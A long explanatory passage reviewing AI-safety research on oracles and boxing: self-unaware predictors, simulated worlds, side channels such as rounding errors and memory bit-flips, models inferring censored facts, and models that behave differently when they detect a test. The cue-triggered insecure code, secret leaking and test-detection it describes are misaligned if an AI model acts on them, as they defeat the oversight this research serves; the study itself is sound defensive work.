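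Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the source of the sugar trail, focuses more on how such beliefs affect action. In another of its examples, a professor wants to be on time for a meeting that he knows will start at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office, and he gets up only when he comes to believe that the meeting starts now. Perry had also invented Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library at Stanford. Lingens reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library, and he still doesn't know who or where he is. He is in much the same position as the oracle with its newspaper.

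These cases support Byrnes's claim as a point of logic, because a complete description of the world does not entail an answer to the question "Which one am I?". But Lingens and the gods have a point of view and can ask that question, even though they can't answer it. The oracle is supposed to have no point of view, and Lewis's and Perry's work doesn't show whether a learning process would give it one.

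The logical gap is also easier to cross than it sounds, because evidence can support a guess without entailing it. If the biography mentions a scar on Lingens's left hand and he finds one on his own left hand, he has some evidence that he is Lingens, and a few more matches would nearly settle it. Lewis suggested that the gods might be unable to locate themselves because they see every part of their world equally well, so nothing marks the place they see it from. A real predictor's view is uneven, since its data come from some websites and not others and stop at a certain date. A system that already had the idea of being somewhere could use this unevenness to work out where it is.

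A system that acts and sees the results has a much faster method. Suppose Tern can switch a lamp in its server room on and off, and receives live video from 10,000 server rooms, including its own. The lamps in the other rooms flicker at random. Tern switches its lamp in a random sequence and looks for a lamp that follows it. An unrelated lamp has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten switches in a row, so about ten wrong lamps would still fit. After 30 switches, the chance that even one wrong lamp fits is roughly 1 in 100,000. Tern can then identify its room by correlation, without being told anything about it.

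A system that never sees its own effects cannot use this method. If the video were a year old, the lamps in it would match Tern's switching only by chance. Training a model to predict old text is similar, but less so once people post a model's writing online and train later models on it. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* describes a hypothetical language model that sees more and more conversations in which it wrote the lines, and asks whether it might start to notice that it is the one speaking. Many of those lines would come from an earlier version, so the model would have to recognise a closely related model before it could recognise itself.

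### What deliberate influence requires

In the discussion under his post, Byrnes explained that to influence the world on purpose, a system has to know about its own processing steps, for example that it has just written a 0 into a certain register. It also has to know what those steps cause, for example that the programmers will see the 0 and change their behaviour. A system with both kinds of knowledge can learn how its decisions affect the rest of the world. Tern needed both to find its lamp. If it had kept no record of its own switching, it would have seen 10,000 flickering lamps and had no reason to prefer any of them.

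A commenter pointed out that a system would stay self-unaware, and so lack knowledge of its effects, if no feedback loop ever brought it information about itself. The commenter doubted that anyone could achieve this, since almost any data a system in the world receives will have been touched by its own activity. The commenter had once worked for a company that sold advertising insights and scrubbed customers' personal details from the data it exported. The scrubbed data met the legal standard, but the company later worked out that it could still narrow any customer's identity to about three people on average. This is one person's recollection and concerns people rather than machines, but the mechanism is general, because several harmless details can together single out a person or a place, as the time stamps and the burst water main did for Tern's site.

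Byrnes agreed that cleaning the data would be very difficult and proposed removing the system's knowledge of its own steps instead. The oracle could then read anything about the effects of oracles, because it would have no record of its own activity to connect with what it read. He saw this as a hardware and software design problem, closer to computer security than to data cleaning. Engineers might mark some variables as information about the world and others as information about the system, and use a program to verify that the two never mix.

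He also described a toy construction that he called unrealistic. Engineers would list a vast number of possible world-models, none with an entry for "me", "my knowledge" or "my actions". A simple controller would run every model forward, compare its forecast with the next bit of data, and adjust the model's probability. If one model gave the bit that arrived a probability of 0.8 and another gave it 0.4, the odds would double in favour of the first, and ten such bits would multiply them by 1,024. After working through 100,000 years of video and every document ever written, the controller would output the best model, without any of the models ever introspecting.

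However, a world-model without the label "me" can still contain something that serves the same function. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI forbidden to represent a freezer in the basement could build another variable that did the freezer's job. Similarly, a world-model might contain an entry for a program in Mexico and use its own workings to predict what that program will do. The controller would favour such a model if it predicted the data better. The model probably wouldn't predict old newspapers any better, but it might do better on pages that discuss the oracle's latest answers.

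Language models raise a further difficulty because each word they produce in a reply becomes part of the input for the next, although nothing has to mark it as their own. Byrnes's separation would have to cover this loop as well as any record of what happens inside the machine.

### Whether anyone could build it, and whether it would be enough

One commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but said that nobody knew how to build one. Of Byrnes's three examples, the commenter expected both the neural network and the brain-like program to develop models of themselves, and said the brain-like program sounded much like a human, who is self-aware. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it. The commenter also couldn't see how to tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware. Byrnes replied that a search through a huge space of predictors might,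 if done right, find a best one that could not reflect on itself, but this reply doesn't provide a method. His definition depends on what a system's world-model contains, so designers who could not read the model would have to judge by behaviour, and a system that never mentioned itself in a test might still have a concept of itself.

Another commenter thought that Byrnes had picked the wrong property and that the danger comes from agents, which choose actions by their predicted consequences. An agent needs a set of possible actions, a world-model with a free parameter for the action it takes, and a criterion for ranking outcomes. For each possible action a, it estimates the probability P(o | a) of every outcome o, and picks the action with the best expected outcome. A pure predictor estimates only which text is likely to come next.

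Suppose someone types "The safest bank in town is". The predictor supplies the name it predicts will come next, while an agent chooses a name by comparing what readers would do with their savings after seeing each one. Deleting the sentence "I am running on this computer" from the agent's memory, or adding it to the predictor's, would not change which of them is an agent.

Byrnes found this very reasonable, but he wasn't sure what would happen once a model-builder included itself in its models. He also hoped that engineers could verify a separation between world-knowledge and self-knowledge without understanding everything else in the system. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a free parameter for "whatever this system outputs" is a working representation of the system's own actions, which Byrnes wanted to exclude. The commenter's version is more precise about what designers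 should look for, which is how the system selects its outputs.

The same commenter was pessimistic because agents are so useful that anyone with a powerful model of the whole world would soon build one around it. Byrnes did not dispute this. He thought people would always be tempted by more powerful and less safe designs, but that the oracle only had to be good enough to help with whatever came next, such as designing a safe agent. Other commenters worried that an optimiser could stumble on a harmful exploit without understanding what it was doing.

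### When the predictor predicts other AIs

Byrnes wrote one paragraph about the idea of asking about a world without AI oracles. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues analyzed the underlying problem at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They suppose that a large language model only predicts what certain "cameras" would show. A language model's camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. Prompting the model means asking what else the camera would record, given that it had recorded the prompt.

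This reveals a gap in Byrnes's precaution. He wanted a scenario in which the discoverers have no AI oracle, but a prompt can supply only observations. An article reporting that nobody has built an oracle could be mistaken or planted. Similarly, camera footage of a diamond in a vault doesn't rule out that a thief has put a screen in front of the lens.

The gap matters more as AIs improve. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from top human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game must have come from a machine. Impressive research could become evidence of an AI author in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 write a short article on the future of AI, and it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". When the attribution came at the top instead, the model gave the author's name as Sophia. The demonstration is only suggestive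 because, as they point out, the model's extra training may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

A predictor that attributes a document to a hostile superintelligence would write its best guess at what that superintelligence would say, even if the predictor itself were neither hostile nor superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a person who tries as hard as possible to do what a malign AI would do, and whose advice nobody should take. On this account, Byrnes's oracle could give a manipulative answer without making any bizarre error. It would only need to consider a manipulative AI possible and receive a sufficiently improbable request.

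Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hostile AI already existing in secret and being able to fake any document. If human researchers would have a 1 in 10 chance of producing the requested document, the chance that the AI produced it is about 1%. If they would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance, it rises to about 99%. A prompt about future events doesn't remove this problem, because the hidden AI could fake the evidence for those events too.

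Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies, all of which have a cost:

- The prompt could describe a war or disaster that had wrecked the world's chip factories, making a new AI less likely. But it would also make the prompt itself less probable, and it would not exclude an AI that already existed.
- Developers could train the predictor only on older data, from a time when a secret superintelligence was much less plausible. It would then know less.
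- They could remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the predictor learned never to expect any. They would have to catch all of it, and a hostile AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted.
- They could divide a project into many short, plausible requests. These could not build on one another, because a year's research that appears overnight is itself improbable. If each request independently had a 1% chance of drawing on a hostile AI, they should expect to meet one in about 100 requests.

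They conclude that people could use this approach safely only for work that some group of very capable humans could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Beyond that, the predictor would infer that an AI must have done the work. This limit is much lower than Byrnes had hoped for in 2019, when he thought his oracle could guide its own improvement through people.

The predictor may also come to predict itself. If it can tell its own writing from other text, it may notice that it wrote the passage it is continuing. Any continuation is then a correct prediction, because whatever it writes is what it would write. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that recognising such text is easier than producing text that passes as genuine, since checking an answer often takes less work than finding one, just as multiplying two large primes is easier than recovering them from their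 product. Even a predictor with only old data has one clue about later events, its own existence, and might therefore make every scenario lead towards its own creation.

For similar reasons, they doubt that designers could keep a model from knowing that someone is prompting it. They would prefer a model that knows this and still predicts what would follow if the prompt were a real document. Unlike in Byrnes's design, the model's safety would not depend on ignorance of its situation. Their analysis is mostly theoretical, and it assumes that a language model has something like consistent beliefs about who wrote what, which they present as plausible but not established.

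### Byrnes's change of mind

Byrnes added two corrections to *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. He had originally given, as an example of a self-unaware system, any program that takes an input, runs a deterministic computation and gives an output, because a correct computation has the same result wherever it runs. He withdrew the example after a commenter objected that a reinforcement learner can also be a deterministic program. A deterministic program could still conclude "I am a program", and would do so on every machine that ran it. Byrnes had also claimed that Solomonoff induction would never produce a world-model with a statement about itself. He later noted that the method only selects a predictive algorithm, and that it was not obvious whether that algorithm would be self-unaware.

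By August 2019 he suspected that keeping a system from knowing how it works would make it a worse predictor, because it is useful to know how one came to believe something. Historians who remember taking a date from an unreliable chronicle, for example, know to doubt that date. He had also come to think that predictive training could produce a safe oracle even if it knew about itself.

He went further in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), where he called the term "self-awareness" his first and biggest mistake. A predictor could receive a copy of its own internal activity at every step and learn to predict it like any other data, without trying to affect anything outside the program. He now wanted to rule out processing aimed at such outside effects, whatever the system knew about itself.

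Byrnes also conceded that his Hume-style barrier was imperfect. Some people believe that our world is a simulation, and he guessed that a few of them occasionally try to influence whoever is running it. If they were right, they would be trying to affect something outside the only world they had ever known. But people already choose actions for their consequences, so the example shows only that agents can cross the barrier. It doesn't show whether a pure predictor would. His hunch was that a predictor might need a greater leap, since nothing in its training pushes it to consider what its processing does outside the program.

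However, Byrnes left the approach because he had come to believe that AGI probably requires reinforcement learning, which he had thought completely incompatible with the 2019 oracle. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, still thought in early 2023 that language models got most of their abilities from predictive training and that later training mainly directed those abilities. By 2021, though, Byrnes was interested in a predictive world-model only as one component of a larger AI that learns from reward and makes plans. He wrote that even a proof that this component was safe would be "an infinitesimal step" towards showing that the whole AI was safe. To plan, the larger AI would need to represent its own actions and their effects, which the 2019 design left out.

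## Keeping an AI ignorant through simulated worlds and restricted data

An AI that makes plans has to represent its own actions, so it will probably have some concept of itself. Its designers could still try to keep it from learning what it is and where it runs. They could train it in a simulated world, where it would form false beliefs about both, or leave the relevant facts out of its data.

### A world without computers

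*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) proposes testing AIs in a "simbox" (simulation sandbox), a virtual world where agents grow up, learn, cooperate and compete without discovering that it is virtual. Simboxes could range in complexity from a text adventure to a world resembling a whole planet. Human judges watch from outside and score how much each agent does for the others. In the most ambitious tests, one agent becomes powerful enough to take over its world. It can then sacrifice itself to bring all the others back to life, or keep its power forever at their expense.

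These agents would have a clear sense of "I". An agent would know its name and village and believe it was a person in roughly the way people do. But it would have none of the seven beliefs about itself that a fully informed Tern would have. Cannell wants the worlds to be low-tech, so that the agents lack even the words for computation and simulation. Magic would replace technology and let the judges test how inventive an agent is. Some spells would be as destructive as nuclear weapons. The judges would never feed their scores back into the simulation, so the agents couldn't learn to please them.

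Cannell thinks this ignorance would be robust because a mind's abilities depend heavily on the knowledge it inherits. A genius born in a village in 400 BCE might at best become a Plato, but would more likely become a farmer. In a footnote, he concedes that a superintelligence with vast computing power could perhaps infer the rough shape of the outer world from a single lifetime of experience. He expects this to take about as much computing as a whole civilisation does, which the operators would notice. The argument works best for agents of about human ability that run for only a few lifetimes, since the descendants of real villagers did eventually invent computers without hints from outside.

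Some details of the plan would make the secret easier to discover. Cannell expects language models to help write the worlds, and he suggests that people might enter as characters to guide young agents. The language models would have learned from text that often mentions computers, and a human player might accidentally reveal something. Memory is scarce on the chips that would run the agents, so many copies of an agent might share most of what they learn. If 100 copies lived in 100 separate worlds, each would learn almost 100 times faster than its own experience could explain. Cannell suggests that memories from the other worlds could appear as dreams. A curious agent might take these oddities as evidence of something outside its world, although it couldn't work out what from them alone.

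The simulation would also be expensive to run. One reader noted that developers couldn't give the agents the internet, so they would have to simulate the lives and events that generate data. This would take years of simulated time even if the agents learned as quickly as people, and much longer with current methods.

Developers would also use Cannell's agents only to choose a design, which they would then train again outside the simulation to produce the AI that people use. That AI could learn what it is, so the test results are useful only if an AI that knows its situation treats people as well as the ignorant agents treated their neighbours.

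### Suspicion without a leak

Cannell worries less about an agent discovering that it runs on a computer than about it believing that its life is a test. If the agent expects a god to reward good behaviour after death, it has a selfish reason to be kind, and its judges can't tell whether it is altruistic.

Even a weak suspicion that it is being tested could be enough to make a selfish agent behave well. Suppose the agent would gain 10 units by seizing power if nobody is judging it, and lose 1,000 units to punishment if somebody is. If p is the probability it assigns to being in a test, the agent should expect to lose by seizing power whenever 1,000p is greater than 10(1 − p), which happens once p exceeds about 1%. It would then behave well in the simbox, but might stop if it later became convinced that nobody was watching.

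Better isolation wouldn't remove an agent's suspicion that it is in a simulation. As with Tern's 10,000 possible sites, observations that are equally likely inside or outside a simulation don't change the initial probability, so even a perfectly sealed simulation gives the agent no evidence against being in one.

Cannell would therefore design the agents' religions along with their landscapes. Ideally the agents would not believe in divine judgement at all. Failing that, their gods could judge them on something unrelated to altruism, as in the Aztec belief that warriors who died in battle went to accompany the sun. He takes some encouragement from Confucianism, which is not much concerned with an afterlife. But he admits that human societies have repeatedly come to believe in an afterlife with judgement, which suggests that agents resembling people might too.

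Suspicion matters less for containment, because an agent that only suspects it is in a simulation doesn't know what computer it runs on or how to attack that computer. It could still try to talk to whoever might be watching, which requires no knowledge of computers.

### Data that octopuses could have supplied

*Side-channels* (Davidad, 2022) suggests a much stricter rule for what a system may learn from. The training process should receive only inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus minds made of organosilicon had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, a superseded theory of the atom. Such inputs give no evidence for our universe over that one, so the system couldn't use them to learn about human psychology, virology, chemistry or the location of its server.

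Second, the program must be deterministic, so that nothing about a particular machine's surroundings can affect the calculation. It has no access to a clock, a network or a source of randomness, and it runs on error-correcting memory.

Davidad's best example is a program that learns Go by playing against itself, which can become extremely strong without learning anything about the people who built it. A program trained in a simulator of Newtonian physics, with randomly shaped objects, would be more useful to engineers and somewhat riskier. He claims only that these precautions stop information from reaching the program. Its answers can still influence the people who read them, and an outsider with the right equipment could pick up radio emissions from the computer it runs on.

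One of his readers pointed out that rounding errors can reveal how a computer divides up its work. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds down both times and gets 100. If one processor first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total rounds up to 101. A program that knew the original numbers could work out the order of the additions, and perhaps the number of processors. Making the machine deterministic doesn't prevent this, because the rounding errors are still there and are the same every time.

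Davidad replied that octopuses would probably use binary numbers too. He expected at least 10% of alien computers to share one unusual feature of our standard number format, its way of storing extremely small numbers. On that estimate, the feature reveals at most log2(10) ≈ 3.3 bits about the universe outside. The reader answered that every such design choice adds a few more bits, and that nobody knows how many an AI would need. This objection has some force for facts about the machine itself, since knowing the type of processor could help with an attack on it, but much less for virology, because a number format carries almost no information about viruses.

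Hardware faults are another possible leak. Davidad cited a rate of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours and estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. These figures give between 0.0002 and 0.06 expected faults in the training run. A run 100 times as long might have as many as six, but faults from cosmic rays would carry no useful information.

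Another reader was more worried about faults that a program can cause. On some memory chips, writing to one row very rapidly can flip bits in a neighboring row. A program might count the writes it takes to flip a bit and use the count as a crude clock, which could make known timing attacks possible again. The reader wasn't sure this attack would work, and neither the reader nor Davidad tested it. Davidad was confident that careful engineering would prevent it, because blockchain programs already have to run identically on many computers.

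Later that month, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022) took Davidad's argument further by assigning zero probability to an AI learning virology from data that contains none. It argued that once engineers remove every source of nondeterminism, only random errors are left, and nobody can learn anything from them. That is fair for errors caused by cosmic rays, but errors caused by heat or rapid writing depend on the chip's physical layout, so they aren't random in the way the argument requires. "Extremely unlikely" would have been easier to defend than zero.

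### Oracles that know only mathematics

Davidad's argument is about an attacker inside "a pure mathematical function", and an oracle that sees only mathematics comes close to meeting his rule. Prime numbers are presumably the same for every species, so they reveal little about humans. Suppose Tern received formal statements and returned proofs, and an ordinary program checked every step. Tern could settle conjectures and prove algorithms correct without knowing that Rotterdam, people or screens existed, though it might still guess that somebody was asking the questions.

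The questions could reveal a lot about the people asking them. Another species, such as octopuses, might agree on which theorems are true but care about different ones. A series of questions about one type of cipher would suggest that the askers wanted to protect secrets or uncover them, and a question about airflow over a particular shape might suggest an aircraft. Collections of formal mathematics also contain mathematicians' names and comments in English. Developers could replace the names with numbers, delete the comments and mix in random statements, but the oracle would spend some of its time on theorems that nobody wanted.

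The answers are a separate problem, because a person who reads a long proof is exposed to whatever the oracle put in it. People could keep only the checker's verdict that the proof is valid, a single bit of output. They would know the theorem was true but lose the ideas in the proof, which are often what mathematicians want most.

### What the restrictions cost

*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* also claimed that its kind of sandbox has no performance penalty. Davidad had made a similar claim, but he meant that deterministic programs needn't run noticeably slower than others. A system that runs at full speed can still be much less useful because of what it doesn't know.

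A commenter made this objection using the example of designing a faster computer chip. The AI would need to know in detail how today's chip factories work, which tools are available and how compilers turn code into instructions. It would also need an English description of what the customer wanted and a conversation about trade-offs. An unrestricted AI could also design the factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. Almost none of this would be the same in a universe with different physics and customers. The post's author agreed that this might be a big problem but still thought it worth measuring how much developers could withhold.

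The AI could still do a few parts of the job. For example, developers could give it 1,000 blocks and a list of which ones need connecting, and ask it to arrange them on a grid using the least total wire. This is a mathematical puzzle, and the AI could practise on random lists. But the list for a real processor has a structure that would show how people design computers. If the developers also wanted signals to arrive on time, they would have to tell the AI how quickly signals travel along real wires. Each such detail would improve the design and reveal something about our physics.

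Keeping an AI ignorant also conflicts with using it for work that depends on people or markets. An AI can't forecast demand for winter coats if it doesn't know that its customers get cold.

As a compromise, developers might train a model only on books and newspapers printed before 1914. It would learn a great deal about people but nothing explicit about electronic computers, so it would be no help with the chip. If asked what it was, it would probably answer like one of the people whose writing it had learned from, or perhaps like a mechanical man in a story. Clues about what it is could still reach it through a modern preface, a library's cataloguing notes or any later training that taught it to hold a conversation.

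Developers have had strong reasons to choose usefulness. *Boxing might work but we won’t use it* (2023) raised no technical objection to such techniques, but gave up on them because its author no longer believed that people would use them well or even try. By February 2023, Microsoft had put what appeared to be GPT-4 into its Bing search engine with direct access to the internet. Developers were also training models on machine-learning papers and on essays about AI safety, which would include some about how to contain an AI.

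### Inferring a censored fact

Developers who want a system to know about the world but not about certain facts have to remove those facts selectively. Yudkowsky predicted that a system would often reconstruct a removed fact from its effects on everything else. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Connecting the Dots*, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now long out of date.

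The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5 to predict the distance and direction between these places and known cities. No single training example was enough to identify a place. The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't pick a near neighbour, and the researchers added noise so that it couldn't look up a distance it had memorised. Each of ten training runs used 25,225 examples, or 5,045 per hidden city.

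Afterwards, the researchers tested the models on two kinds of question they had not been trained on. The first asked which city each label stood for, without showing any distances. The models named the right city 56% of the time on average. A model that had identified the five cities but matched them to labels at random would have been right 20% of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. When the second kind of question asked them to pick a food typical of the hidden city's country from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they assigned the right answer an average probability of 57%.

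GPT-3.5 did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and didn't let it reason in writing. It essentially failed to identify the cities. This suggests that the models had worked out the answers during training rather than when asked. Such inference is hard to monitor because the model never writes it down.

Another experiment used biased coins. A model has to combine at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from the probabilities a GPT-3.5 model gave which of the two coins it had trained on. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

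The city experiment closely resembles Tern's case. If developers deleted the name of Tern's city but left in a record of network delays, the delays would be clues to its location, much like the distances. However, the researchers hid only which city each label stood for, and the models already knew where Paris was and what people eat there. The training data also consisted of thousands of clean examples about the same few places, whereas clues in ordinary text are rare and scattered among irrelevant material. The researchers found the ability unreliable and thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. They were judging models from 2024 and earlier, and GPT-4's better results gave some reason to expect later models to improve.

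### Removing a whole subject

A more thorough approach also removes everything related to the fact. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

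The strongest filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version sent the documents flagged in the final stage to a small classifier, which restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

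Filtering the data worked well. On questions where a model had to rate each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated knowledge. The effect also held up against 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the researchers had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. However, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the original training data, so a more determined attacker might succeed.

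The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge if someone gave it to them. They did well on 1,000 questions that the researchers wrote from summaries of biology papers when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text prevented this, but the safeguard failed when the researchers gave the models both extra training and the summaries.

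This fits Sahoo and colleagues' argument that filtering the training text isn't enough to prevent self-knowledge when conversations supply the missing facts. Even if developers had removed every mention of Tern's chips and city, Tern could probably work out where it was running from an error message that contained the server's address.

Computing would also be much harder to remove than virology. The filter discarded about one document in twelve to hide one specialised part of biology. Computers come up in a far wider range of writing, including recipes and novels, so a filter that caught every mention might leave little modern text. Nobody has shown that a model trained on the remaining text would be useful.

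O'Brien and colleagues also had another AI rewrite the biology documents with errors, either subtle or blatant, and mixed these versions into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and training the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well, and that the scattered errors didn't form a coherent false belief. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor way to measure a system's ignorance. On the original version of the researchers' test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The failure of the false biology documents suggests that a few false documents about a server in Oslo wouldn't be enough to mislead Tern. Cannell's simbox avoids this problem by making the entire world consistent with the false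 story, but at far greater expense.

### Hiding whether it is a test

Developers might settle for hiding from the system only whether it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derived a limit on how differently a model can behave in tests and in real use, given how much its inputs reveal about which setting it is in. If B is the greatest harm an action can do, the difference in average harm is at most B × √(2I), where I is the information the inputs carry about the setting, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The limit holds only if the same action is equally harmful in both settings, since otherwise even identical behaviour could do more harm in one of them.

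If the inputs reveal nothing, I is zero and the behaviour must be the same. But the limit rises steeply as I increases from zero. If B is 1 and the inputs carry just 0.005 nats, which is less than a hundredth of a bit, the difference can be as large as √0.01, or 0.1. A single careless phrase in a test could reveal more information than that. The formula gives the worst case, and real models may use the clue far less.

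Because removing every clue from the inputs is impractical, Santos-Grueiro tried to train models to ignore them. A small classifier, called a probe, used the activity in a model's last layer to predict which of two settings the model was in. Training rewarded the model for doing its task and penalised it when the probe was right. Santos-Grueiro gradually increased the penalty from 0 to 1.

The models were small and open, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and each had learned three bad habits that depended on a cue. They agreed with a false claim when the user was a flat-earther instead of a scientist, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2026 instead of 2025, and revealed a memorised secret when the prompt said that debug mode was on.

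| Bad habit | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a flat-earther | Stopped only near the maximum penalty | Stopped at about 0.375, then returned |
| Writing insecure code in 2026 | Never stopped | Stopped between about 0.56 and 0.75, then returned |
| Revealing a secret in debug mode | Stopped at about 0.83 | Stopped between about 0.44 and 0.63, returned, then stopped again |

The cleanest success was with Qwen's secret. Qwen stopped revealing it at the same point as the probe stopped detecting debug mode, and could still do its ordinary task. With the flat-earther, the probe's accuracy fell to chance at a penalty of about 0.5, but Qwen kept agreeing until the penalty was nearly twice as strong. Qwen could therefore still act on information that the probe could no longer detect, and a developer who relied on the probe would have declared the model ignorant too early.

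Llama's habits returned as the penalty increased, perhaps because the model had found another way to represent the cue. Santos-Grueiro concludes that this kind of training makes it harder for a model to behave differently in tests but can't guarantee that it won't. The cues were also much simpler than those in a real test. A year or a debug setting appears in the prompt, so developers know exactly what to hide. If a model recognises a test from its style, subject and slightly implausible details, its developers may not know all the clues it is using.

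## Letting an AI know its situation but giving it no stake in it

Designers could let an AI know what it is, where it runs and who reads its answers, but train it so that it gains nothing by using that knowledge. They would then not need to find every clue to those facts, as they would if they tried to hide them. Similarly, a referee who knows both teams well can still be fair if the fee is the same whoever wins. Byrnes had moved towards this view by 2021, when he stopped treating his predictor's lack of self-awareness as the source of its safety.

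Giving an AI no stake in the world is harder than it sounds. Even a perfectly isolated AI that only answers questions affects the world, because people act on its answers.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because someone announced it. Rubi and Johannes, two researchers whom Hubinger mentored, give the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. People buy if it forecasts a rise and sell if it forecasts a fall, which moves prices in the forecast direction. Either forecast would be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't settle which one the oracle should announce.

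Scoring Tern on accuracy can even favour the worse outcome. Suppose people ask Tern for the probability of a banking crisis next year. If Tern announces less than 0.5, depositors stay calm and the true risk is 0.10. If it announces 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true risk becomes 0.95. Tern's score is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if there is a crisis and 0 if there isn't. If Tern announces q and the true risk is p, the expected error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when the forecast equals the true risk, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome still is.

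| Forecast | Risk if people read it | Expected error if people read it | Expected error if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.8125 |

Both forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each is correct once people have read it. But a near-certain crisis is easier to predict than a probable calm, so an oracle that minimises its error on published forecasts would announce 0.95. It would do so even if it had no other reason to prefer a crisis. Rubi and Johannes worry about an extreme version of this incentive. Life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or a hostile AI is in control.

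### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a way to remove an oracle's incentive to get itself released without hiding anything from it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that the box was perfect but were pessimistic about everything else. They assumed that the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Release would earn it the maximum reward, so an ordinary reward-maximising oracle would give that answer.

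A counterfactual oracle gives its answer, and chance then determines whether anyone reads it. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which nobody ever sees the answer and an automatic program stores it, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Negative squared error is one example.

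The oracle now gains nothing by persuading readers to open the box, because its reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads its answer. It does best by reporting the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. In the banking example that value is 0.10. A forecast of 0.95 would have an expected error of 0.8125 if nobody read it. If only one answer in 100 is erased, every expected reward is 100 times smaller, but the ranking of the answers stays the same. Even if Tern knew exactly who its readers were and how to frighten them, it would have no reason to do so. The argument requires an automatic scorer that the oracle cannot manipulate.

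Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was erased before anyone read it, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If the forecast was published, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned only from erased forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because it was predicting the profits companies would have made without publication.

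Whether this is a defect depends on the question. If the oracle forecasts a flood, people want to know what will happen if they do nothing, so they can act. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that forecasts of risk should become self-negating prophecies. But an investor who wants to know next month's price in a market that follows the oracle would get the wrong number.

Training an oracle with erasures also requires real-world tests and many questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the oracle will answer "will this medical treatment work?" usefully only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. If one answer in 100 is erased, 2,000 training examples require about 200,000 questions, and the oracle learns nothing from each erased answer until the outcome is known. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the imagined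 world that the oracle uses for planning, so users receive every answer. But without real erasures, people would have no direct way to check the oracle's forecasts of what happens when nobody reads them.

#### When someone else's forecast is public

If an answer is erased, the person who asked will probably want to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate a second asking and forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes think operators would probably ask repeatedly anyway, perhaps in different words, and the rule cannot bind other companies.

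Suppose a rival company also has a counterfactual oracle, and a published forecast of at least 0.5 from either oracle would start the rush on the banks. If Tern predicts that the rival's oracle will announce 0.95, the risk is 0.95 even when nobody reads Tern's answer, so Tern announces 0.95 too. The rival's oracle can reach the same answer by predicting Tern's. Both could equally well settle on 0.10. Hiding one answer at a time therefore doesn't rule out a crisis, even though neither oracle is trying to cause one.

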